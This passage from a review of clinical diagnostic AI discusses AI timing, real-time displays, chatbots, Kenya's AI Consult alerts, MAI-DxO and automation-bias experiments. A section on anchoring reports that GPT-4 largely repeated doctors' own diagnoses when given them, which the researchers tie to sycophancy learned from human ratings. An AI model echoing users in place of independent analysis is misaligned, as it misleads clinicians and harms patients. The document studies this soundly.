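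In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in the case and read the program's analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered using only their usual sources. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the program's response, and revised or kept their answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors in the AI-second group, before seeing the program's response | 75% |
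| The same doctors afterwards | 82% |
| Doctors in the AI-first group | 85% |
| The program alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from about 2 points in favour of AI second to about 8 in favour of AI first. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

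AI-first doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part closest to what would happen to a patient. That part was worth four marks, so the advantage was about a third of a mark per case. It was one of several secondary results, and the statistical test treated cases as independent even though each doctor had answered several. The finding is a reason to run a larger trial, but it is too weak to decide which order a hospital should use.

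The 75% is also an imperfect baseline, because the trial had no separate group of doctors who worked without AI. It comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so the rise to 82% includes anything these doctors would have gained by reconsidering on their own. They also knew that help was coming and may have tried less hard at first. However, 75% is believable, because doctors without AI scored about the same on these cases in the earlier GPT-4 trial on diagnosis. In previous experiments, doctors who reconsidered without help improved only slightly, so a second look is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

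### When the program anchors on the doctor

When the program gives its analysis after the doctor's, the two opinions are supposed to be independent, but Everett and colleagues noticed that the program often repeated what the doctor had written. They sampled 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette, and compared the program's analysis with three diagnoses from a doctor in the AI-second group. The program's list contained all three diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it was given only the case. For the doctor's proposed next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

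The program had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. But those answers were already in its input, and language models tend to agree with their users. The researchers connect this tendency to training on people's ratings of model responses, since people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

Suppose the emergency doctor enters pneumonia, bronchitis and pleurisy (inflammation of the lining around the lungs). If three of the five diagnoses the program lists are the doctor's own, only two can be new. The doctor may also take the overlap as confirmation, although the program has mostly repeated the doctor's ideas. This could be one reason why the AI-second group scored lower on final diagnoses and next steps, though the trial cannot show that it was.

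A program's anchoring on the doctor's answers is easier to prevent than a doctor's anchoring. A hospital could have the program analyse the case before receiving the doctor's answers, then have it compare them with its own. The doctor would still judge first, and neither initial judgment would influence the other. The percentages apply to a version of GPT-4 and may differ for newer models, but withholding the doctor's answers at first would be a sensible precaution with any model.

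### Order in the reading of images

A radiologist usually has the whole image from the start, so an early cue can prompt fewer questions. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them.

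When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its results from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had judged first. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. Seeing the AI first helped slightly when it was right and hurt slightly when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. Judging first did not take noticeably longer.

The study also estimates how much a flag by itself influenced the radiologists. The AI marked a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Among those who had judged first, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. They rarely changed an answer after seeing the AI's results, so their jump mostly reflects real differences between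 the findings. The other 13 points are a rough measure of the triangle's influence. Most of the anchoring involved findings that were not urgent, which suggests that the radiologists relied less on the flags when a mistake could be dangerous.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for late support. Specialists marked arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings, using AI either from the start or as a final quality check. Compared with unaided work, the late check improved measures based on the total number of arousals about four times as much as having AI from the start did. Timing had no significant overall effect on how accurately the specialists marked individual arousals. Many still preferred having the AI from the start because they thought it made them faster and more confident. A department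 that let its staff choose the timing might therefore get less accurate arousal counts.

### How far doctors move after giving an answer

Support that comes after doctors form their own impression keeps that impression independent, but it can help only if they are willing to change their minds. The GPs in England and Greece rarely did, and the veterinary radiologists revised only about 5% of their answers that differed from the AI's.

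Doctors may be more willing to change their diagnosis when the program is clearly better than they are. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. PULSE's first choice was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for early-career specialists. Five of these specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then again after reading PULSE's answers. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their errors in cases where PULSE had disagreed with them.

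These specialists had good reason to take advice, since the cases were rare and outside most doctors' experience. They also had to diagnose each case again, whereas the English GPs could keep what they had written. These differences make it risky to conclude from the GP experiments that late support fails because doctors will not revise their diagnoses. It may have failed there because a long, unranked list gave the GPs little reason to prefer any one alternative.

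Making a judgement first does not remove the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final answer. Their final answers reflected their own first estimates only slightly more than the AI's. The AI's influence was greater under time pressure, when a hospital might most want an independent first judgement to protect against it.

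### Writing down a guess before the list appears

Early support can still come after the doctor's own first impression. Participants in the Canadian early group wrote down their first ideas before they used Isabel, and a doctor could do the same in a real visit before asking any questions. That would preserve an independent judgement and leave time to ask about the calf.

In three online experiments with written cases, family physicians in England gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty, then saw a list of suggestions before receiving more information. The list had no clear and consistent effect on their certainty, their search for information or how often they changed the diagnosis. Some physicians may have used it to reassure themselves. The odds of changing the diagnosis were about twice as high when the list left out the most likely diagnosis as when it included it, but no higher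 than for physicians who saw no list.

The experiments were short, offered little information to search for and used only one or two cases per physician, so they may have missed an effect that would appear in longer consultations. Having to state a diagnosis and a level of certainty may also have committed the physicians to their first answer. A doctor who has just typed "pneumonia" could be reassured if the program then shows pneumonia too. The program could avoid this by showing only diseases the doctor has not named, but the doctor would have to write down a guess first.

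## Cues during questioning, and checks on a working diagnosis

After making a first guess about the woman's diagnosis, the emergency doctor still has to question her, examine her, choose tests and decide whether "chest infection" is good enough to act on. An AI program can supply cues at any of these steps. Designers have tried three arrangements, which differ in who or what starts the exchange. A running display follows the conversation and keeps suggestions on the screen throughout the visit. A chatbot responds only when the doctor types a question. A background check reads the record as the doctor fills it in and interrupts only when it finds a possible problem.

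| Design | What starts the exchange | Step of hypothetico-deductive reasoning it mainly serves | Example from the woman's visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running display | The conversation with the patient | Generating hypotheses and gathering cues | She mentions the coach journey, and the screen adds embolism and a prompt to ask about her legs |
| Chatbot | The doctor's question | Whichever step the doctor asks about | The doctor asks what else could cause the shadow on the X-ray |
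| Background check | A possible problem in the record | Evaluating the working diagnosis and the plan | The doctor enters "chest infection", and an alert points to her low oxygen level |

The steps overlap in practice. A background check can also help a doctor gather cues, for example by showing that nobody has measured the patient's pulse.

### A display that follows the conversation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a running display with 13 family doctors from Madrid's public health service. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations online with simulated patients, whose answers were generated by a language model following a script. The doctors could ask questions and request a physical examination or simple tests, but not laboratory work or scans. The 260 consultations used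 40 deliberately difficult cases, and the researchers randomly assigned each consultation to AI or no AI.

The program transcribed the conversation and displayed a changing differential diagnosis with short reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. It had no access to the script, so it could suggest asking about the patient's legs, but it would have no information about a sore calf unless the doctor asked.

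At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, and three other family doctors judged them without knowing whether the AI had been visible. The percentages below are adjusted for differences between doctors and between cases.

| | With the display | Without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among up to three | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6) |
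| Right diagnosis among the first two | 70.7% | 57.9% | 12.8 points (3.1 to 23.2) |
| Right diagnosis first | 57.0% | 47.8% | 9.2 points (−1.0 to 20.1) |

The display helped doctors list the right diagnosis, but it is unclear whether it helped them rank that diagnosis first. The researchers chose the longer list as their main measure because the consultations ended before any scan or laboratory test could establish the diagnosis. That is reasonable, since a doctor who ranks embolism third can still order the scan that finds it.

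Consultations with the display lasted 364 seconds on average, compared with 329 seconds without it, an increase of 10.7%. This adds little time to one visit, but a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would need about another quarter of an hour. The extra time does not seem to explain the benefit, which remained after the researchers adjusted for consultation length.

The comparison favoured the program because the researchers told doctors in both groups not to use any other reference. Doctors without the display had to rely on memory, while the others had a program that drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. In an ordinary clinic, a doctor can look something up or ask a colleague. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge that such help might have narrowed the gap, and that their experiment cannot show by how much.

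At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the program. The blinded judges and the public release of the data make it less likely that this interest affected the scoring. But these safeguards don't correct for the choice of comparison group, so the study needs to be repeated with both groups able to use their normal sources.

The benefit seemed to depend heavily on how hard the case was. The display raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter, perhaps because it gave doctors who already had the right answer reasons to abandon it. Doctors also agreed with wrong suggestions somewhat more often when they could see them, though chance could explain that difference.

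However, a statistical effect could produce much of this pattern. The researchers measured a case's difficulty by how often doctors without AI got it wrong, and on average only three such doctors saw each case. If those few doctors happened to do badly, the case counted as hard, and the next doctors would probably do better with or without the display. Likewise, if they happened to do well, the case counted as easy, and later doctors would probably do worse. The researchers call these results exploratory for this reason.

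The experiment also cannot show whether the list of diagnoses or the suggested questions produced the effect. The list would help a doctor who had not thought of a disease, while the questions might help one who had but did not know how to look for it. A trial that showed some doctors only the questions could separate these effects, and might also show whether prompts that name no disease avoid some of the danger of wrong suggestions.

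### A chatbot the doctor can consult

In the last weeks of 2023, the most widely cited trial of a chatbot gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The cases already included the history, examination and test results, so the trial tested how doctors interpret findings and evaluate hypotheses, but not the questioning that a running display is meant to improve.

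The physicians gave the same kinds of answers as the doctors in Everett's later trial, including findings for and against each diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The chatbot may still have helped the doctors in the first comparison, since the confidence interval ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 did slightly better, though the difference could have been chance. The 92% is less precise than it looks because it came from three runs through the same six cases. The confidence interval for GPT-4's advantage over the doctors without it ran from 2 to 30 points.

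Even so, something kept the physicians from benefiting from a program that outscored them. There are several possible explanations, and the trial tested none of them:

- The physicians may not have known how to ask. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while 29 of the 50 physicians used chatbots less than once a month or had never used one.
- The chatbot may have been the wrong kind of help. Goh and colleagues suggest that a program might do more good if it pointed out the findings that did not fit the doctor's diagnoses.
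- The physicians may have seen correct answers and preferred their own. This is a common reading of the result, but *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.
- The scoring may have suited the program. Many of the points were for listing findings for and against each diagnosis. A language model does that at length, while a doctor with an hour for six cases may write down only the findings that decided the matter.

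*From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of a trial by Everett and colleagues, explains that the result prompted them to build a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Doctors who answered first scored higher after reading the model's analysis. In the later trial by Goh and colleagues on treatment decisions, physicians with an ordinary chatbot outscored those without one. Cusacovich and colleagues also cite a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country as evidence that gains may depend on first training doctors to use such programs.

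In light of these trials, the 2024 result describes only one arrangement, in which doctors with little experience of chatbots were given one without instruction. Some summaries don't account for the newer trials. In October 2026, Sánchez called the 2024 study the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning and concluded that AI had not improved it. That was already wrong, because Everett's and Qazi's trials had appeared by then. But the newer trials used different cases, programs and procedures from the 2024 one, so we can't tell from them which of the four explanations was right.

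### A check that runs in the background

Doctors often fail to ask for advice when they need it, which limits every chatbot, however good its instructions. Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, cite evidence that how hard a case feels is a poor guide to how well a doctor is doing. Early diagnostic programs made matters worse by requiring more than 15 minutes of data entry and returning 20 to 30 possibilities.

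Ramnarayan and colleagues tested Isabel, which was quicker to use, as a reminder that appeared in every case. Seventy-six British doctors and students recorded their decisions about simulated cases of sick children, then could revise them after seeing ten suggested diagnoses. The average number of cases in which each person left out an important diagnosis fell from 5.5 to 5.0, and each case took about a minute longer. Participants could not reread the case before revising their answers, so rereading does not explain the improvement. But the improvement was small, and correct reminders did not always work. One participant who had left out meningitis saw it on the list and still did not add it.

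The largest tests of a background check come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's first program ran only when a clinician asked for it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes a button that sent the patient's record to GPT-4 with one of four standard questions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

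In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with AI Consult, a check that runs automatically. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs, the program sends what has been entered so far to GPT-4. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert marks a serious concern and appears in a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

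The designers first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. This was often too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. The English general practitioners who rarely changed a diagnosis after entering it were working at a computer, without a patient, so clinicians may be even more reluctant to change a diagnosis they have committed to when a patient is in the room.

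Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who could see the alerts with 49 who could not, over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly assigned the clinicians to the two groups within each clinic. Independent physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and looked for errors, without knowing who had seen alerts. The table covers the main period of the study. Its error rates are calculated from the reported reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

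| Type of error | Visits with an error, no alerts | Visits with an error, alerts | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are large benefits for a program used in real clinics, but the physicians judged the visits from notes, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with alerts wrote about 600 characters per visit, and those without wrote 490. A clinician who asked about fever but didn't record the answer would seem to have made an error, and an alert could remove that apparent error without changing the patient's care. Two physicians reading the same notes also agreed only modestly on whether there was a diagnostic error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4, funded the study and took part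 in the analysis.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with alerts and 13.0 without. Most of the extra time came in visits where the program had run many times, presumably because clinicians were going back to fix what it had flagged.

### How clinicians' habits changed, and whether patients did better

In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left red alerts unresolved in almost as many visits as clinicians for whom the program ran silently. The reduction in diagnostic errors was only 6%, which could have been chance. Penda then sent coaches, chose respected colleagues to promote the program, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The benefit should therefore be credited to the program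 and the coaching together.

Clinicians who saw alerts also came to set off fewer of them. The share of their visits in which the program's first response to any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who didn't see alerts. Those who saw them had apparently learned what would trigger a red response and dealt with it beforehand. They may have been practicing better medicine, such as checking a child's breathing rate without a reminder, or may only have learned what to type. In either case, they were still working with the alerts switched on.

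Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This is not a clear difference, and only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients seek treatment elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of care. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had wanted the drugs.

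Two deaths suggest what an alert might prevent. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died. The program had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but it was running silently, so the clinician could not see them. In the group with alerts, an infant with a low oxygen level died although the program had recommended oxygen. The clinician may never have seen that advice, because red alerts were not yet being displayed reliably.

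*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether patients benefit. The trial ran in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from something like a missed diagnosis.

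Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the comparison group.

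The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Few programs could reduce failures that much, since most primary-care patients recover whatever the clinician does. The researchers estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

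A panel of Kenyan family physicians again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult, with the odds of a better rating about 70% higher for both. This panel was also reading notes, but there is some evidence that clinicians changed their behaviour. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, nearly four times the cost of running the language model. The spending analysis was unplanned, however, and the trial found no difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly.

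The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in just 28%. Since clinicians rejected the advice entirely in only about 230 visits, the panel must also have objected to at least about 490 in which they followed some or all of it. Presumably these clinicians often did the easy part and left out something important.

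Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no coaching or incentives. It also began only four days after that study ended, in the same network, so any clinician who had learned from the alerts and then worked without them would have made the two groups more alike. The trial does not rule out a benefit to patients, but it gives hospitals no reason to expect a large one from installing such a program without coaching or incentives.

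### A program that asks the questions itself

Some programs go through the whole cycle without a doctor. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of the company's Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The program has to request each finding and order each test before it gives a diagnosis. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, says it simulates a panel of clinical experts. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

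An earlier version of the test had the same flaw as the Spanish experiment. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that its 21 doctors could not use search engines or textbooks, or consult colleagues, and got 19.9% right. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) wrote in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that generalists in the newer study scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. If the two sets of doctors were otherwise similar, looking things up helped about as much as Cusacovich's display. The Spanish comparison would therefore probably have been closer if both groups had kept their references.

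The physicians in Microsoft's study were still at a disadvantage, because in a hospital a specialist or a team would normally take over cases this difficult. Journals also tend to publish cases because they are unusual, so a high score on them does little to show how often the program would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

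MAI-DxO outperformed the doctors even though it had to choose its own questions and tests. In the written cases of the 2024 trial, by contrast, a person had already gathered the right findings. Language models can therefore do well without that help, and programs can generate good cues for the middle of a visit, including which question to ask next.

A doctor who receives those cues will not necessarily be right 83% of the time. MAI-DxO controls the whole sequence, so each of its questions builds on the last, whereas a program that advises a doctor has to work with whatever the doctor chose to ask. The doctor also has to notice the suggestion, take it seriously and check whether it is true. In the 2024 trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. The red alerts in Kenya were mostly good, but clinicians seldom followed them fully.

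### What it costs to check a cue

Some cues are much easier to check than others, which may partly explain why a program's benefit to doctors doesn't match its skill. Checking can take time and money, expose the patient to risk, or require knowledge that the doctor lacks. The hypothesis is that cues help most when doctors can check them easily, because they can then act on good suggestions and discard bad ones without having to trust the program.

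WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives an example of a quick check. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with prompting her to catch a heart murmur in an infant who would otherwise "have just gone home". She needed only a stethoscope and a few seconds to find that something was wrong, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

A flag for pancreatic cancer is far more expensive to check. In *Clinical Decision Support Tool for Early Pancreatic Cancer Detection in Primary Care* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), 11 Australian general practitioners tried a program that raises such flags, with actors playing patients. It highlighted unexplained weight loss or newly diagnosed diabetes, either of which can be an early sign of the cancer. The doctors found it a useful prompt, but worried about unnecessary tests,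 costs and frightened patients. Pancreatic cancer causes at most about 1% of new diabetes cases in people aged 50 or over, so scanning 100 of these patients would find about one cancer at most.

The doctors preferred to begin with simpler tests, and the program's advice already partly followed this approach. For a patient with new diabetes and no other warning sign, it recommended repeating a blood test after three months of treatment, and considering a scan only if the diabetes had not responded as expected. Starting with the cheaper blood test spares many people an expensive scan they do not need, but it delays the diagnosis for anyone who has cancer.

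Breast screening is the best case for the hypothesis. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. A radiologist can check a suspicious area in seconds by looking at it, because the cue and the evidence are in the same image.

| MASAI result | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
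|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found more cancers without alarming more healthy women, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The final check on a suspicious mammogram requires the woman to come back for more tests and perhaps a biopsy. An analysis of the first 80,033 women in the trial found that radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. The radiologists' quick look at the image seems to have filtered out most of the program's false alarms before women were called back. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

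MASAI differs from the chatbot trials in too many other ways to settle the question. Its radiologists were specialists looking for one disease, and its program was trained only for that task. The program also sorted the mammograms by risk, so that most needed only one reader, and the trial measured the effect of the whole system. Any of these differences could explain why AI helped more with mammograms than with open-ended diagnosis.

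In the Kenyan results, AI Consult reduced errors in the history and examination by 32%, but errors in the choice of tests by only 10%. The hypothesis predicts this difference, because a clinician can respond to an alert about the history by asking another question, while an extra test takes time and costs the patient money. However, gaps in the history are also the errors that fuller notes are most likely to remove, whether or not care improves.

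The 2024 chatbot trial seems to count against the hypothesis. All the findings were on the page, so physicians could quickly compare GPT-4's suggestion with the evidence, yet the chatbot barely raised their scores. One possible explanation is that even a quick check can require knowledge. A physician can't judge whether a rare disease fits a set of findings without knowing what the disease looks like. Staal's residents had the same problem when they looked at the evidence against a wrong diagnosis and accepted the diagnosis anyway. A murmur or a spot on a mammogram is easier to check for someone who already knows what an abnormal one is like.

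The Spanish display fits this version of the hypothesis fairly well. It clearly improved the lists of three diseases, to which a doctor can add a suggestion without proof. Its benefit was uncertain for the disease ranked first, because that choice requires evidence, which was hard to get without laboratory tests or scans. But none of these studies varied the effort needed to check a cue while keeping the cue the same. An experimenter could tell every doctor that the woman might have an embolism, and tell only half of them which questions would help to confirm it.

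Quick checks also tend to give weak evidence. A program that suggested embolism and prompted the doctor to ask about calf pain would have to add that a painless calf does not rule out embolism.

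## Wrong cues and missing cues

Suppose the program in the emergency department had displayed "chest infection, 85%" and the doctor had sent the woman home with antibiotics. The program might not have caused the error, though a reviewer might blame it, because the doctor in the original visit also settled on chest infection at first, without any program. A missing cue can also mislead. If a program normally flags possible embolisms and shows nothing for this woman, the doctor may take this as a sign that she has no clot.

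### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available information should have led the user to reject it. A doctor shows this bias by accepting the machine's suggestion of "chest infection" despite the patient's sore calf and long journey, or by overlooking a visible problem because the machine did not mark it.

Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer encountered, whether or not it came from a machine. A doctor who types "chest infection" and then dismisses a correct alert about embolism is anchoring on their own answer. A doctor who suspects embolism but drops it when the program shows pneumonia is showing automation bias rather than anchoring, because they abandoned their first answer for the program's. When the program's wrong answer comes first, the two biases are hard to tell apart.

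Following a program that turns out to be wrong can also be reasonable. If a program is right in 95 of 100 similar cases and a doctor in 75, a doctor who finds no evidence against the program's answer should usually accept it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Doctors also make the opposite mistake of overriding a program they should follow. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find that people tend to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do so most.

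A doctor and a program can independently make the same mistake when a case is misleading. Cusacovich and colleagues could measure this because their program also ran during the consultations without AI, where doctors could not see its suggestions. Its main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. The doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% when they could not. About seven in ten of the matches that occurred with the display would probably have occurred without it. The difference of 17 percentage points has a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the display may have had no effect or a large one.

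The same study suggests that doctors were not good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. In the raw counts, showing a wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points, from 40% to 57%. Showing a right one raised agreement by about 18 points, from about 64% to 82%, assuming the program's main suggestion was correct in all the other consultations.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, treats it as a sign of resilience that people agree with incorrect recommendations less often than with correct ones. The Spanish doctors complicate this reassuring interpretation, because their answers matched incorrect recommendations less often even when the recommendations were hidden from them.

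### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation, and medicine had examples well before chatbots. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Some patients then received drugs they did not need.

In the best-known experiment with AI suggestions, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

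Accuracy among the least experienced radiologists was 79.7% with a correct suggestion and 19.8% with a wrong one. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, so this 60-point gap combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. For example, if these radiologists would have been right 60% of the time without AI (an invented figure), correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40.

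A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided reading. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In half the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows the results of both experiments, grouped by the readers' experience.

| Experience | Mammograms right, correct suggestion | Mammograms right, wrong suggestion | Brain scans called normal, no AI | Brain scans called normal, false AI mark |
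|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience reduced the effect in both experiments. It seems to have removed the effect for the brain scans, but that result comes from only three very experienced readers and ten scans.

In a larger experiment from 2022 and 2023, described in The Hospitalist, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the unaided baseline when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations,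 and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a newer chatbot trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and everyone could also use conventional references.

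| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the physicians did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the affected cases and the accuracy of the first choice by about 37 points. Like Dratsch's study of radiologists, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it cannot show how far the physicians fell below their unaided level.

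Physicians may follow wrong advice just as readily when they think it came from a person as when they think it came from AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse regardless of its label. Radiologists thought less of the advice labelled as AI, but the researchers found no such difference among physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays. Staal's residents were also badly misled by wrong suggestions that supposedly came from a colleague. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in rejecting plausible advice.

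In all these experiments, researchers planted errors or chose cases to mislead. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it shows little about how a doctor responds to the occasional wrong assessment.

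### Cancers that the AI did not mark

A doctor can at least disagree with a wrong suggestion. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the AI marks nothing. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the program made many mistakes. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women as suspicious.

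On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. This drop is measured against unaided reading, unlike the drop among Dratsch's radiologists.

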